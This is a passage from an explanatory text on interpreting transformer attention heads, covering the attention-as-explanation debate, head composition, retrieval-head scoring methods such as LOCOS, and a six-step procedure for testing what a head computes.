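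Researchers argued over a similar question in 2019, mostly about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks, with one attention layer on top, to classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if attention explained the output, the words with high weights should affect it most, and very different weights should change it. Neither held consistently. One network gave a film review the same negative rating when they moved the attention from "waste" to "was". They suggested that the network's vector for each word may mix in information from all the others, while a heatmap assigns the weight to that word alone. In a simpler network without such mixing, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was about 0.65 on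 film reviews, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced the alternative weights, since Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. They managed to train networks that reached the same predictions with different weights, but these weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had. They also used both the original weights and their own alternatives to guide a simple classifier that sees each word on its own, which scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or one faithful to the model's computation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the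 dispute moved researchers from looking at attention patterns to removing heads.

### A head that avoids places that belong together

The same kind of mixing explains why the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory" to "a". Luger and colleagues first listed the tokens this head attends from most on average, and the tokens it attends to most. Both lists were mostly places, with some names of people and teams. This suggests that the head links places with each other and people with their teams. But in a text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" and not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player.

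They then wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, even though Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe. Based on how often words occur together, one would probably expect the opposite, because a club's name should appear more often near the names of its own players.

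For a systematic test, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities and then state that they "are all cities in" some country. Four of the cities are in that country and one is foreign. In 98% of cases, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The head's QK circuit explains this. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vector for each country in the phrase "The country X" and its key vector for each city in "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average query across countries from each query and the average key across cities from each key. They then measured the cosine similarity between queries and keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

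| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar. The head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of this similarity, so a country's own cities get low attention scores. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

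This geometry does not raise the scores of cities elsewhere. They receive more attention because the weights have to sum to one. Suppose the query is at "France", four French cities each have a score of −2, Osaka has a score of 0, and all other tokens receive negligible attention. The exponentials are 0.135 for each French city and 1 for Osaka, and they sum to 1.54. Osaka then receives 65% of the attention and each French city about 9%. The attention map would show a strong link from "France" to "Osaka", although nothing in the head connects the two. The head has instead learned a relation between France and the French cities, each of which receives little attention on the map.

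The countries and cities came from separate phrases, so the geometry can't be a side effect of the list format, but it could still come from word identity alone. A large enough table of token pairs, with a low entry for "France" and "Paris" and for every similar pair, would reproduce the results on the 185 sentences. To rule out such a table, we need a case where the head responds to a place at a position with no place name.

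### What an earlier head left at "a"

The text about the trip to Zambia is such a case. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Same-set suppression would explain the drop, because an earlier head had attended to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features at the "a".

The formula for the attention score shows why the later head's attention pattern cannot reveal this. Let $t$ be the position of "Ivory", $i$ the position of the "a" and $j$ the position of "chikumbuso", and mark the earlier head with a prime. The vector at the "a" is then

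$$x_i = r_i + a'_{i,j}\, W'_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where the last term is what the earlier head brought from "chikumbuso" and $r_i$ is everything else. Substituting this into the later head's score gives

$$s_{t,i} = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_i \;+\; a'_{i,j}\; x_t^{\top} W_{QK} W'_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The second term depends on "chikumbuso", even if the later head doesn't attend to that word. An average over all occurrences of the pair "Ivory" and "a", like the averages in Adler and colleagues' table, would mostly reflect texts in which the "a" is unrelated to Zambia.

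Same-set suppression does not fully explain this example. In the test sentences, the head attended from a country to the city that did not fit, but here it attends from the country that doesn't fit to a position that matches the rest of the text. This did not surprise Luger and colleagues, who regard their test sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour. The weights for the other 51 African countries are harder to explain, because their median of 0.27 is less than a third of the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. If the head only checked whether two places belong together, those countries should have received weights much closer to Ivory Coast's.

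The head's behaviour on ordinary text also fits this pattern less well. When Luger and colleagues went back to the texts they had started from, they found that some were not about places at all. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and many were hard to classify. They describe same-set suppression as "part of what this head does with places", not as a full account of even the examples with places. They also analysed only where the head attends, not what it writes, so we don't know what the model uses the suppression for.

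### Three ways in which heads combine

The earlier head changed the later head's key, so this is K-composition, which also makes induction heads possible. Elhage and colleagues describe two other kinds. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's query and changes which keys that query matches. In V-composition, the output becomes part of a value, and the later head passes on the information the earlier one retrieved.

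V-composition can make an attention map misleading even when the map correctly shows where the head attends. Suppose a head gives position $i$ a weight of 0.9, and an earlier head at position $i$ gave position $j$ a weight of 0.8. Information from $j$ then reaches the current position with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the later head's map shows only $i$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head with its own attention pattern. That pattern is the product of the two heads' attention matrices, and the pair's OV circuit is the product of their OV matrices. If one head attends to the previous clause and another attends to the subject of a clause, the pair could carry information from the subject of the previous clause.

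There are far more possible pairs than heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, but about 508,000 pairs in which one head could feed another. Most of these pairs may not matter. Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer model without MLPs and estimated how strongly each head in the second layer reads from each head in the first. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W'_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\; \lVert W'_{OV} \rVert_F},$$

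where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. At first, the only significant composition seemed to be between one previous-token head and the induction heads. They later found a bug in the code behind this result. The corrected plot contains more composition, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a separate test, removing all the virtual attention heads had little effect on this model's predictions, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that they matter more in larger models.

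They also connect composition to the 2019 dispute. If a head acts alone, its attention pattern shows fairly directly what it does, but each of the three kinds of composition can make this reading fail. For example, when an induction head attends to "Sue" after "Mary", its pattern explains well why the model predicts "Sue". But the previous-token head that makes this possible would look like a trivial positional head if studied alone. A one-line program would reproduce its attention pattern almost perfectly, but would not show that later heads use its output to find repeated text.

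Attention patterns are less misleading when each weight is multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position. Elhage and colleagues use these value-weighted patterns because heads often attend heavily to positions with short value vectors, such as attention sinks, and the weighting makes those positions less prominent. The weighted patterns show how much a head moves from each position, but not what information it moves.

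### Finding retrieval heads by counting exact copies

What a head writes matters most when a model has to find something in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads responsible. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from the needle. A head earns credit for a token if the model is generating that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which this happens:

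$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g$ the set of tokens for which the head earned credit. If the needle has ten tokens and the head earns credit for nine, its score is 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% had a score of zero. Models derived from the same base model, for example by further training on long texts or on chat, had largely the same retrieval heads.

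These heads do contribute to copying. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle gave eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads masked, the model gave a fluent but different answer. Masking these heads also lowered Mistral-7B's performance on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, but hardly changed its performance on questions it answered directly from memory. When models with no heads masked made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as idle heads do.

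For exact copying, then, counting matches between the attended token and the generated one works well. Other researchers still use this definition, including Ma and Okazaki (2026) in *From Interpretability to Performance*. But people often ask questions that can't be answered by copying a phrase, and a head that helps with those may never attend to the word the model is about to produce.

### Scoring a head by what it writes

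Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used a benchmark called NoLiMa. Like an ordinary needle test, it hides a sentence in a long text, but it asks about the sentence in different words, so the model has to use the sentence's meaning. The highest average retrieval score of any head was 0.97 on an ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute this drop to the scoring rule, not to a difference in how the model retrieves information.

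Their alternative, which they call LOCOS, measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the correct answer. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_y$, and the model obtains the logit of $y$ from the dot product of $u_y$ with the final residual stream. With the attention weight $a_{t,j}$, the value $v_j$ and the output matrix $W_O$ from the attention formula, position $j$ contributes

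$$\phi_{t,j} = a_{t,j}\; u_y^{\top} W_O\, v_j .$$

The weight $a_{t,j}$ depends on where the head attends, and the rest of the product depends on what the head would write from there. If a head attends strongly to a position but writes something unrelated to the answer, the contribution is close to zero.

A head might also raise the answer's logit from every position, for instance because the answer is a common word. To remove this effect, LOCOS compares the hidden sentence with the rest of the text. If the sentence has $n$ tokens and the text has $N$, the contrast at one step is

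$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{sentence}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{sentence}} \phi_{t,j} .$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to match the length of the hidden sentence. A head's final score is its average contrast over all steps at which the model generates a correct answer token, counting only tests that the model answered well enough.

Gema and colleagues give an example with a head in Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open-weight model. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. The answer is "Yuki", a character's name, and the hidden sentence contains "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki. The head gives "Kiasma" an attention weight of only 0.08, but this position adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". If another head gave "Kiasma" a weight of 0.30 but wrote something unrelated to "Yuki", a ranking by attention would put that head first, although it would add nothing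 to the answer.

The 12 tokens of the hidden sentence contribute 4.7 in total. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. The contrast is therefore 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Without scaling to 12 tokens, the head would appear to get most of its answer from irrelevant text.

The OV circuit can't transform "Kiasma" into "Yuki" by itself, although Gema and colleagues describe it as doing so. The circuit is a fixed matrix, and NoLiMa uses three characters for each entry, so "Kiasma" has to lead to different names in different tests. If a head writes "Yuki" when attending to "Kiasma", the vector at that position must already contain information about Yuki that earlier layers brought from elsewhere in the sentence. The head may then mostly be passing on a name that another head put there, which is V-composition. In another example from Gema and colleagues, a head attends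 to "Paris" and writes "France", and in that case the OV matrix could store the connection.

### Does removing these heads stop retrieval?

To test the heads that LOCOS selects, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over a set of texts. The head then spreads its attention in almost the same way for any text, but its OV circuit is unchanged. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one. On 800 new NoLiMa tests, the unaltered Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

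| How they ranked the heads in Qwen3-8B | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on an ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS with attention weights only | – | 0.148 |

Removing randomly chosen heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS therefore finds a group of heads that the model needs for this task and that the retrieval score largely misses.

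The last row of the table replaces the contribution $\phi_{t,j}$ with the plain attention weight $a_{t,j}$ but still compares the hidden sentence with the rest of the text. This version ignores what the heads write, yet it still brings the score down to 0.148. About half of the difference between LOCOS and the best retrieval score therefore comes from measuring attention better, without requiring an exact match, and only the other half comes from the OV circuit.

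Which method does better depends on the model. In Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads reduced the score to 0.077 with LOCOS and to 0.346 with the attention-only version. LOCOS also did better in Google's Gemma-3-12B, while the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better when many heads were ablated. Ablating 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118 with the attention-only version and to 0.369 with LOCOS.

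Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS misjudged heads in Gemma-3-27B because later layers change what a head writes before it reaches the output. A learned linear correction closed much of the gap when they removed many heads, but it was worse than plain LOCOS at picking the most important few. They concluded that, in this model, where a head attends is a better guide to its effect than any of the linear measures they tried of what it writes. Looking at the OV circuit is therefore not always better than looking at attention.

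A more basic objection is that the test is circular. LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing them will make that answer less likely whether or not they retrieve anything. To answer this, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the correct answer, but mainly from outside the hidden sentence. If the objection were right, removing these heads should have hurt performance about as much. Instead, the model's score stayed near its original level, as it did when random heads were removed.

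This control is weaker than it looks because a head that attends to the hidden sentence and lowers the logit of the answer also gets a negative score, as Gema and colleagues note in an appendix. We wouldn't expect a model to get worse without such heads. The control answers the objection only to the extent that the removed heads support the answer from other parts of the text, and Gema and colleagues do not report how many do.

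The results on other tasks are more convincing. With the LOCOS heads ablated, models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer questions about well-known facts and do simple arithmetic, so the heads do not just support correct answers in general. They also mattered on two benchmarks that were not used to select them. Ablating 50 heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to follow an object as people carry it around. The results for other models were mixed. Six models were tested on both benchmarks, and ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. On MuSiQue, ablating the literal retrieval heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

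The name "non-literal retrieval heads" also implies a sharper division than the evidence supports. Ablating the same heads made exact copying worse in five of the six models, although performance on NoLiMa fell more in all six. So the top heads seem to include some that help with both kinds of question.

A high LOCOS score also doesn't mean that a head is important on its own. Gema and colleagues also tested individual heads in two models with activation patching, copying a head's output from a run with the hidden sentence into a run where the sentence was missing or scrambled. Only two of the ten heads that mattered most in this test were in LOCOS's top ten for Qwen3-8B, and only three for Gemma-3-12B. Some of the disagreement may be because other heads can make up for a single missing one. LOCOS may also overrate heads whose contribution is canceled by later layers.

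LOCOS can also underrate heads, because it measures only how far a head's output points directly towards the answer. A head may instead write something that affects where a later head attends, or that an MLP turns into the answer. The head that wrote Zambian features at the "a" did the first of these. LOCOS would probably score such a head near zero, even if the model could not find the answer without it.

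## How can the function of an unexplained head be identified?

LOCOS starts with a question whose answer is known and identifies heads that help produce that answer. Researchers often have the opposite problem, where a head stands out on some measure but nobody knows what it does. The six steps below combine methods from several groups. Each step rules out some explanations of the head's behaviour but leaves others open.

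### Step 1: Measure the head on varied text

The obvious first step is to read the texts that activate a component most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be misleading for neurons, which in their study are single entries of BERT's final vector for a sentence. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and listed the ten from each that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the pattern differed between collections. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia reported events on a particular date, and in the top sentences from novels, characters took an object, such as a business card, out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

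Two annotators then judged such lists without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in the same vector space, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A pattern in a neuron's list is therefore not good evidence that the neuron has a meaning. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, while each collection fills its own region of the space. The list for a direction comes from the cluster that lies furthest along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

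Top examples can mislead about heads too. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had singled out for finding the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of its top examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, since such questions are rare there. The top examples alone might therefore never reveal the head's connection to test questions, though a description based only on test questions would be too narrow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels heads using its own test inputs instead of taking labels from earlier work, because a head's role depends on the kind of text.

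The sample should therefore cover several kinds of text and include weak and random examples. Weak examples show where a head does not respond although we would expect it to. Without them, for instance, we could not discover that "twitter" in a web address switches off the feature that Friedman and colleagues studied. Mixing in examples from random directions and having annotators label everything blind also helps measure how often people see a theme where there is none.

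### Step 2: Fit a surface baseline

Once we know which texts a head responds to, we can check how much of the response surface statistics predict. This requires a number for the response. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, use one that combines where a head attends with how much it writes. For a text of $n$ tokens, the value at position $i$ is

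$$m_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} a_{t,i}\,\lVert W_O v_i\rVert ,$$

the average attention that the position receives, multiplied by the length of the vector the head writes from it. The sum of $m_i$ over a passage shows how much the head writes there in total.

Here is how such a test could go, with invented numbers. We measure a head on 1,000 passages and record each passage's position in its document, its length, its average word frequency, its type-token ratio and its punctuation density. A linear regression on 800 of the passages gives

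$$\text{predicted response}=0.10+3.0\times\text{punctuation density}+0.5\times\text{type-token ratio},$$

with coefficients near zero for the other three statistics. We then apply the formula to passages that played no part in the fit, four of which are shown here.

| Held-out passage | Punctuation density | Type-token ratio | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
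| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

The squared errors sum to 0.045. Predicting the mean response of 0.90 for every passage would have given a sum of 0.185. The baseline therefore accounts for 1 − 0.045/0.185, or 76%, of the variation in these four passages. The held-out passages should come from other documents, because passages from the same document share topic and vocabulary.

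A score of 76% would leave little need to propose that this head tracks formality, but it would not prove that the head counts punctuation marks. Formal and informal texts differ in punctuation, so a head that tracked formality could produce the same fit.

Maiorca and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although not on a single head. They averaged the attention that each word in a document receives over the heads of 67 models, then predicted this average from five groups of properties: position, surface form (such as length and capitalisation), word frequency, predictability and grammatical role. On held-out documents, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average. A single model's own attention had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of the other 66, so 0.88 is a fairer standard for the baseline than a perfect 1. Grammatical role was the best single group, but identifying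 it requires a parser, and measuring predictability requires a language model, so a baseline of surface statistics alone would probably have scored below 0.52. Position predicted nothing because they had removed its effect from the average before the fit.

A baseline can fail even when it contains the right statistics, if they are in the wrong form, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.88 may not be due to meaning. Suppose a head responds with strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 tokens after a line break (again invented numbers). The best straight line is flat at 0.3 and explains none of the variation. A yes-or-no predictor for "8 to 12 tokens after a line break" explains 98% of it. Real heads can behave like this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes first-layer heads that use the line break as an attention sink, each at its own range of distances, and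 most of them also favour longer tokens.

Interactions between properties cause similar failures. A head might respond to commas only in long sentences, and a formula that adds separate effects for commas and sentence length would miss much of this. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can also create patterns that no list of word properties includes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found an early head that attends from the second piece to the first. Researchers can add more rules, as Hayes and colleagues did with their library of programs, but a list of rules is never complete.

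Unusual text can also make a head look unexplained. Adler and colleagues split each head's departure from their table of averages into a part due to unexpected attention and a part due to unexpected content at the attended positions. In GPT-2, the attention part was larger on random tokens (0.22) than on natural text (0.18), even though the order of the random tokens hardly mattered to the model's predictions. It was larger because the table fits such text badly. The content part was smaller on random tokens (0.07) than on natural text (0.11).

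Averaging can also hide a function. When Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the table, several previous-token heads were among those that differed least from it. The tokens that come before a given word average out to ordinary word-pair statistics over many texts, but the table doesn't show which token came just before the word in a particular text.

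### Step 3: Form a hypothesis from feature pairs

If the baseline leaves much of the response unexplained, the next step is to find what else the head might be responding to. Luger and colleagues built a tool for this, HeadVis, which has several views. One plots all the heads in a model by measures such as their induction score, so that unusual heads stand out. Others show the tokens that a head attends to most, or example texts grouped by how strongly the head attends in them. Another projects a head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most, where separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use this last view only to generate hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

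For a particular pair of positions, HeadVis can list the QK attributions, which are the pairs of features whose contributions add up to the attention score. It can also break down what the head writes into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one in the output.

Before explaining why a head attends somewhere, we need to know whether that head matters for the behaviour in question. Kamath and colleagues measure this with a head loading. Suppose feature $j$ is active at position $i$ and influences feature $k$ at position $t$ in the next layer. One head's share of the influence is

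$$a_{t,i}\; f_j(x_i)\; f_k(x_t)\,\big(d_k^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_j\big),$$

where $f$ stands for a feature's activation and $d$ for its direction, as before, and $f_k$ is measured in the next layer. The loading is large only if the head attends to position $i$ and its OV circuit turns feature $j$ into something that points along feature $k$.

Kamath and colleagues used these tools to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a yes-or-no question. The model answered "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". They expected it to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Similar features at "banana" fed into the answer in both prompts, so the features alone did not explain why the answers differed.

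The head loadings showed that different heads carried the information in the two prompts. In one group of heads, "yellow" features at the query position and "banana" features at the key position raised the attention score, while "red" features lowered it. In a second group, "yellow" lowered the score and "red" raised it. Kamath and colleagues call the first group concordance heads and the second discordance heads, and propose that both check whether two things fit together.

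An explanation of this kind covers one pair of positions in one text and leaves out how positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues also say they name each head for what it does in the prompt under study, and don't expect that to be all it does.

### Step 4: Change one property at a time

One can test a hypothesis by writing pairs of texts that differ only in the proposed property. If a head seems to attend to the person who is thanked, swapping the names in "John thanked Mary" can rule out word counts as the explanation, and rewording it as "Mary got thanks from John" can rule out the order of the names.

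Such a test controls only for the alternatives its author thought of. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether the current token has occurred before. It compared each head's response to repeated tokens with its response to synonyms and with a baseline. Four heads responded to repeats at 51 to 146 times the baseline, and one of them, head 0 in layer 3, missed only one repeat in 238. A further control showed that this head attends strongly to all the earlier text, repeated or not, so the paper relabelled it. Adler and colleagues, following an earlier study, still list it among the heads that detect duplicate tokens.

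When it is hard to write texts that hold everything else fixed, one can measure the simpler behaviour separately and subtract it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) asked which heads attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. That word came just before the ambiguous word, so any previous-token head would seem to qualify. The study therefore subtracted each head's general attention to the previous word. In a model with 410 million parameters, 11 heads still attended significantly more to the disambiguating word. These heads may be tracking meaning, but the paper makes the more modest suggestion that they may specialise in modifiers that come before a noun. Deciding between the two explanations would require a test with modifiers in the same position that leave the noun ambiguous.

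Even a well-controlled comparison shows only what changes the head's response. The model may ignore what the head then writes.

### Step 5: Intervene on the model

Removing heads one at a time to find which ones a model needs is slow and can miss heads that can substitute for each other. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) tests all the heads in a model together. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged), and adjusts the gates to make the correct text for a task as likely as possible. Unlike in the gate experiment by Voita and colleagues, the model's weights stay fixed, so the remaining heads can't learn new functions.

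A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the head may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes its gate away from 1. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice, from a shared starting point, with a small extra term in the loss:

$$-\sum \log P(y \mid x; G)\;-\;\lambda \sum_{h}\sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first sum measures how badly the model predicts the correct text $y$ for the prompts $x$. The second term uses $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate value and is clipped to keep it bounded. This term pushes gates open when $\lambda$ is positive, giving the values $G^+$, and closed when $\lambda$ is negative, giving $G^-$. Because the push is weak, it mainly moves gates that matter little to the task.

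| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | No change |

For example, a head with $G^+=0.9$ and $G^-=0.1$ gets 0.1 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.81 for irrelevance.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and task, they fitted the gates ten times with different random seeds. The first two columns of figures give the overall share of heads scoring at least 0.5, and the last two give the range across the four models.

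| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

About a quarter of the heads facilitated the syntax task, but hardly any did so in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If two heads can do the same job, one run may keep the first and another the second. A single run that labels a head "facilitating" therefore shows only that the head belongs to one sufficient set, not that the task requires it. Kadem and Zheng note that common tests of importance assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever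 else is present. The variation between runs suggests that this assumption often fails for heads.

The classes predicted the effects of ablation. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made the correct text more likely until none of those heads were left. This is a limited check, because the gates had been fitted to the same measure. Activation patching provided a more independent check. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that patching had identified as important had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. This comparison used each head's highest score across 10 or 20 runs.

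A variant of the method separates working out what a task is from carrying it out. To give the plural of a word, for example, a model must first work out from examples or an instruction that the prompt asks for plurals. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that made the model fail on prompts with examples but succeed on prompts with instructions, and then did the reverse. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When plurals were the sixth task, the gates meant to disable instructions reduced accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 0%, and on example prompts only from 98% to 92%. The gates meant to disable examples reduced accuracy on example prompts to 0%, but also reduced accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 21%. Identifying a task from examples and identifying it from an instruction seem to rely on partly different heads, and how well the two can be separated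 depends on the task.

Causal head gating shows which heads matter for a task, but not what they compute, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. To test a hypothesis about what a head computes, an intervention has to change the property named in the hypothesis. In the banana example, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the query inputs of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This supports the proposed mechanism much better than an ablation would, because removing the heads would only show that the model uses them.

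Backup heads can also hide the effect of a targeted intervention. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the first "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", but they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head begins to. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. A test on a single head might therefore have shown almost no effect, even if the hypothesis about that head was right.

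### Step 6: Predict new cases and count the failures

A hypothesis is most useful if it predicts how the head will behave on text that nobody has looked at yet. For example, one head attends from "776" to "1", and both its attention patterns and its QK attributions suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then changed only the year in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later ones. The 13 failures out of 1,000 cases are consecutive, so the description is missing something systematic.

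A head's function is hard to confirm without a precise hypothesis, as the head that answers multiple-choice questions shows. Across many texts, it seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with positions where the model is about to produce such content. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single function, but they could not confirm this. Their description is so loose that it is hard to tell which examples would contradict it. They note that a person or another model could check every example against a clear written description and flag those that don't fit.

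The test cases should include many random positions, and overall accuracy is a poor way to score a description of the head on them. Suppose a head is active at 50 of 1,000 random positions, and a description predicts activity at 60 positions and is right about 40 of them (invented numbers). With 20 false alarms and 10 misses, its accuracy is 97%, but predicting "never active" would score 95%. Two more informative measures are the share of its predictions of activity that were right (two thirds) and the share of active positions it found (80%).

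### Thresholds and significance tests for head labels

Going through all six steps for every head in a model is impractical. Researchers who want to label all the heads usually compute a score for each and label those that exceed a threshold, so the labels depend on the choice of score and threshold. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured induction by attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, instead of attention to the copy itself, about one head in eight received a different label.

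In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tried to standardize how such labels are assigned. For each proposed role, they defined the set of tokens that a head with this role should attend to. A "local" head, for example, should attend to the current token and the two tokens on each side. They scored each head by dividing its average attention to the tokens in this set by its average attention to all tokens. If five tokens in a 20-token sentence receive 60% of the attention, the score is (0.6/5)/(1/20) = 2.4.

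Pande and colleagues measured the heads of BERT on 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks and labelled a head if its mean score was significantly above 3, using a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level. They used the test to guard against outliers, having found heads that averaged above 3 but failed it. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. They describe no correction for testing 144 heads for several roles, but with p-values this extreme, a correction would probably have changed few labels.

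The threshold is a bigger problem. In a 12-token sentence, a local head can't score above 12/5 = 2.4 even if all its attention is local. In a 100-token text, it reaches a score of 3 with only 15% of its attention local. Testing the mean also doesn't fully protect against outliers. Suppose a head scores 1 (no preference) on 900 inputs and 30 on the other 100. Its mean is 3.9 with a standard error of about 0.28, so it passes easily, although it shows no preference in 90% of cases. The labels also overlap. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, and a significance test for each label can't establish which label explains the attention.

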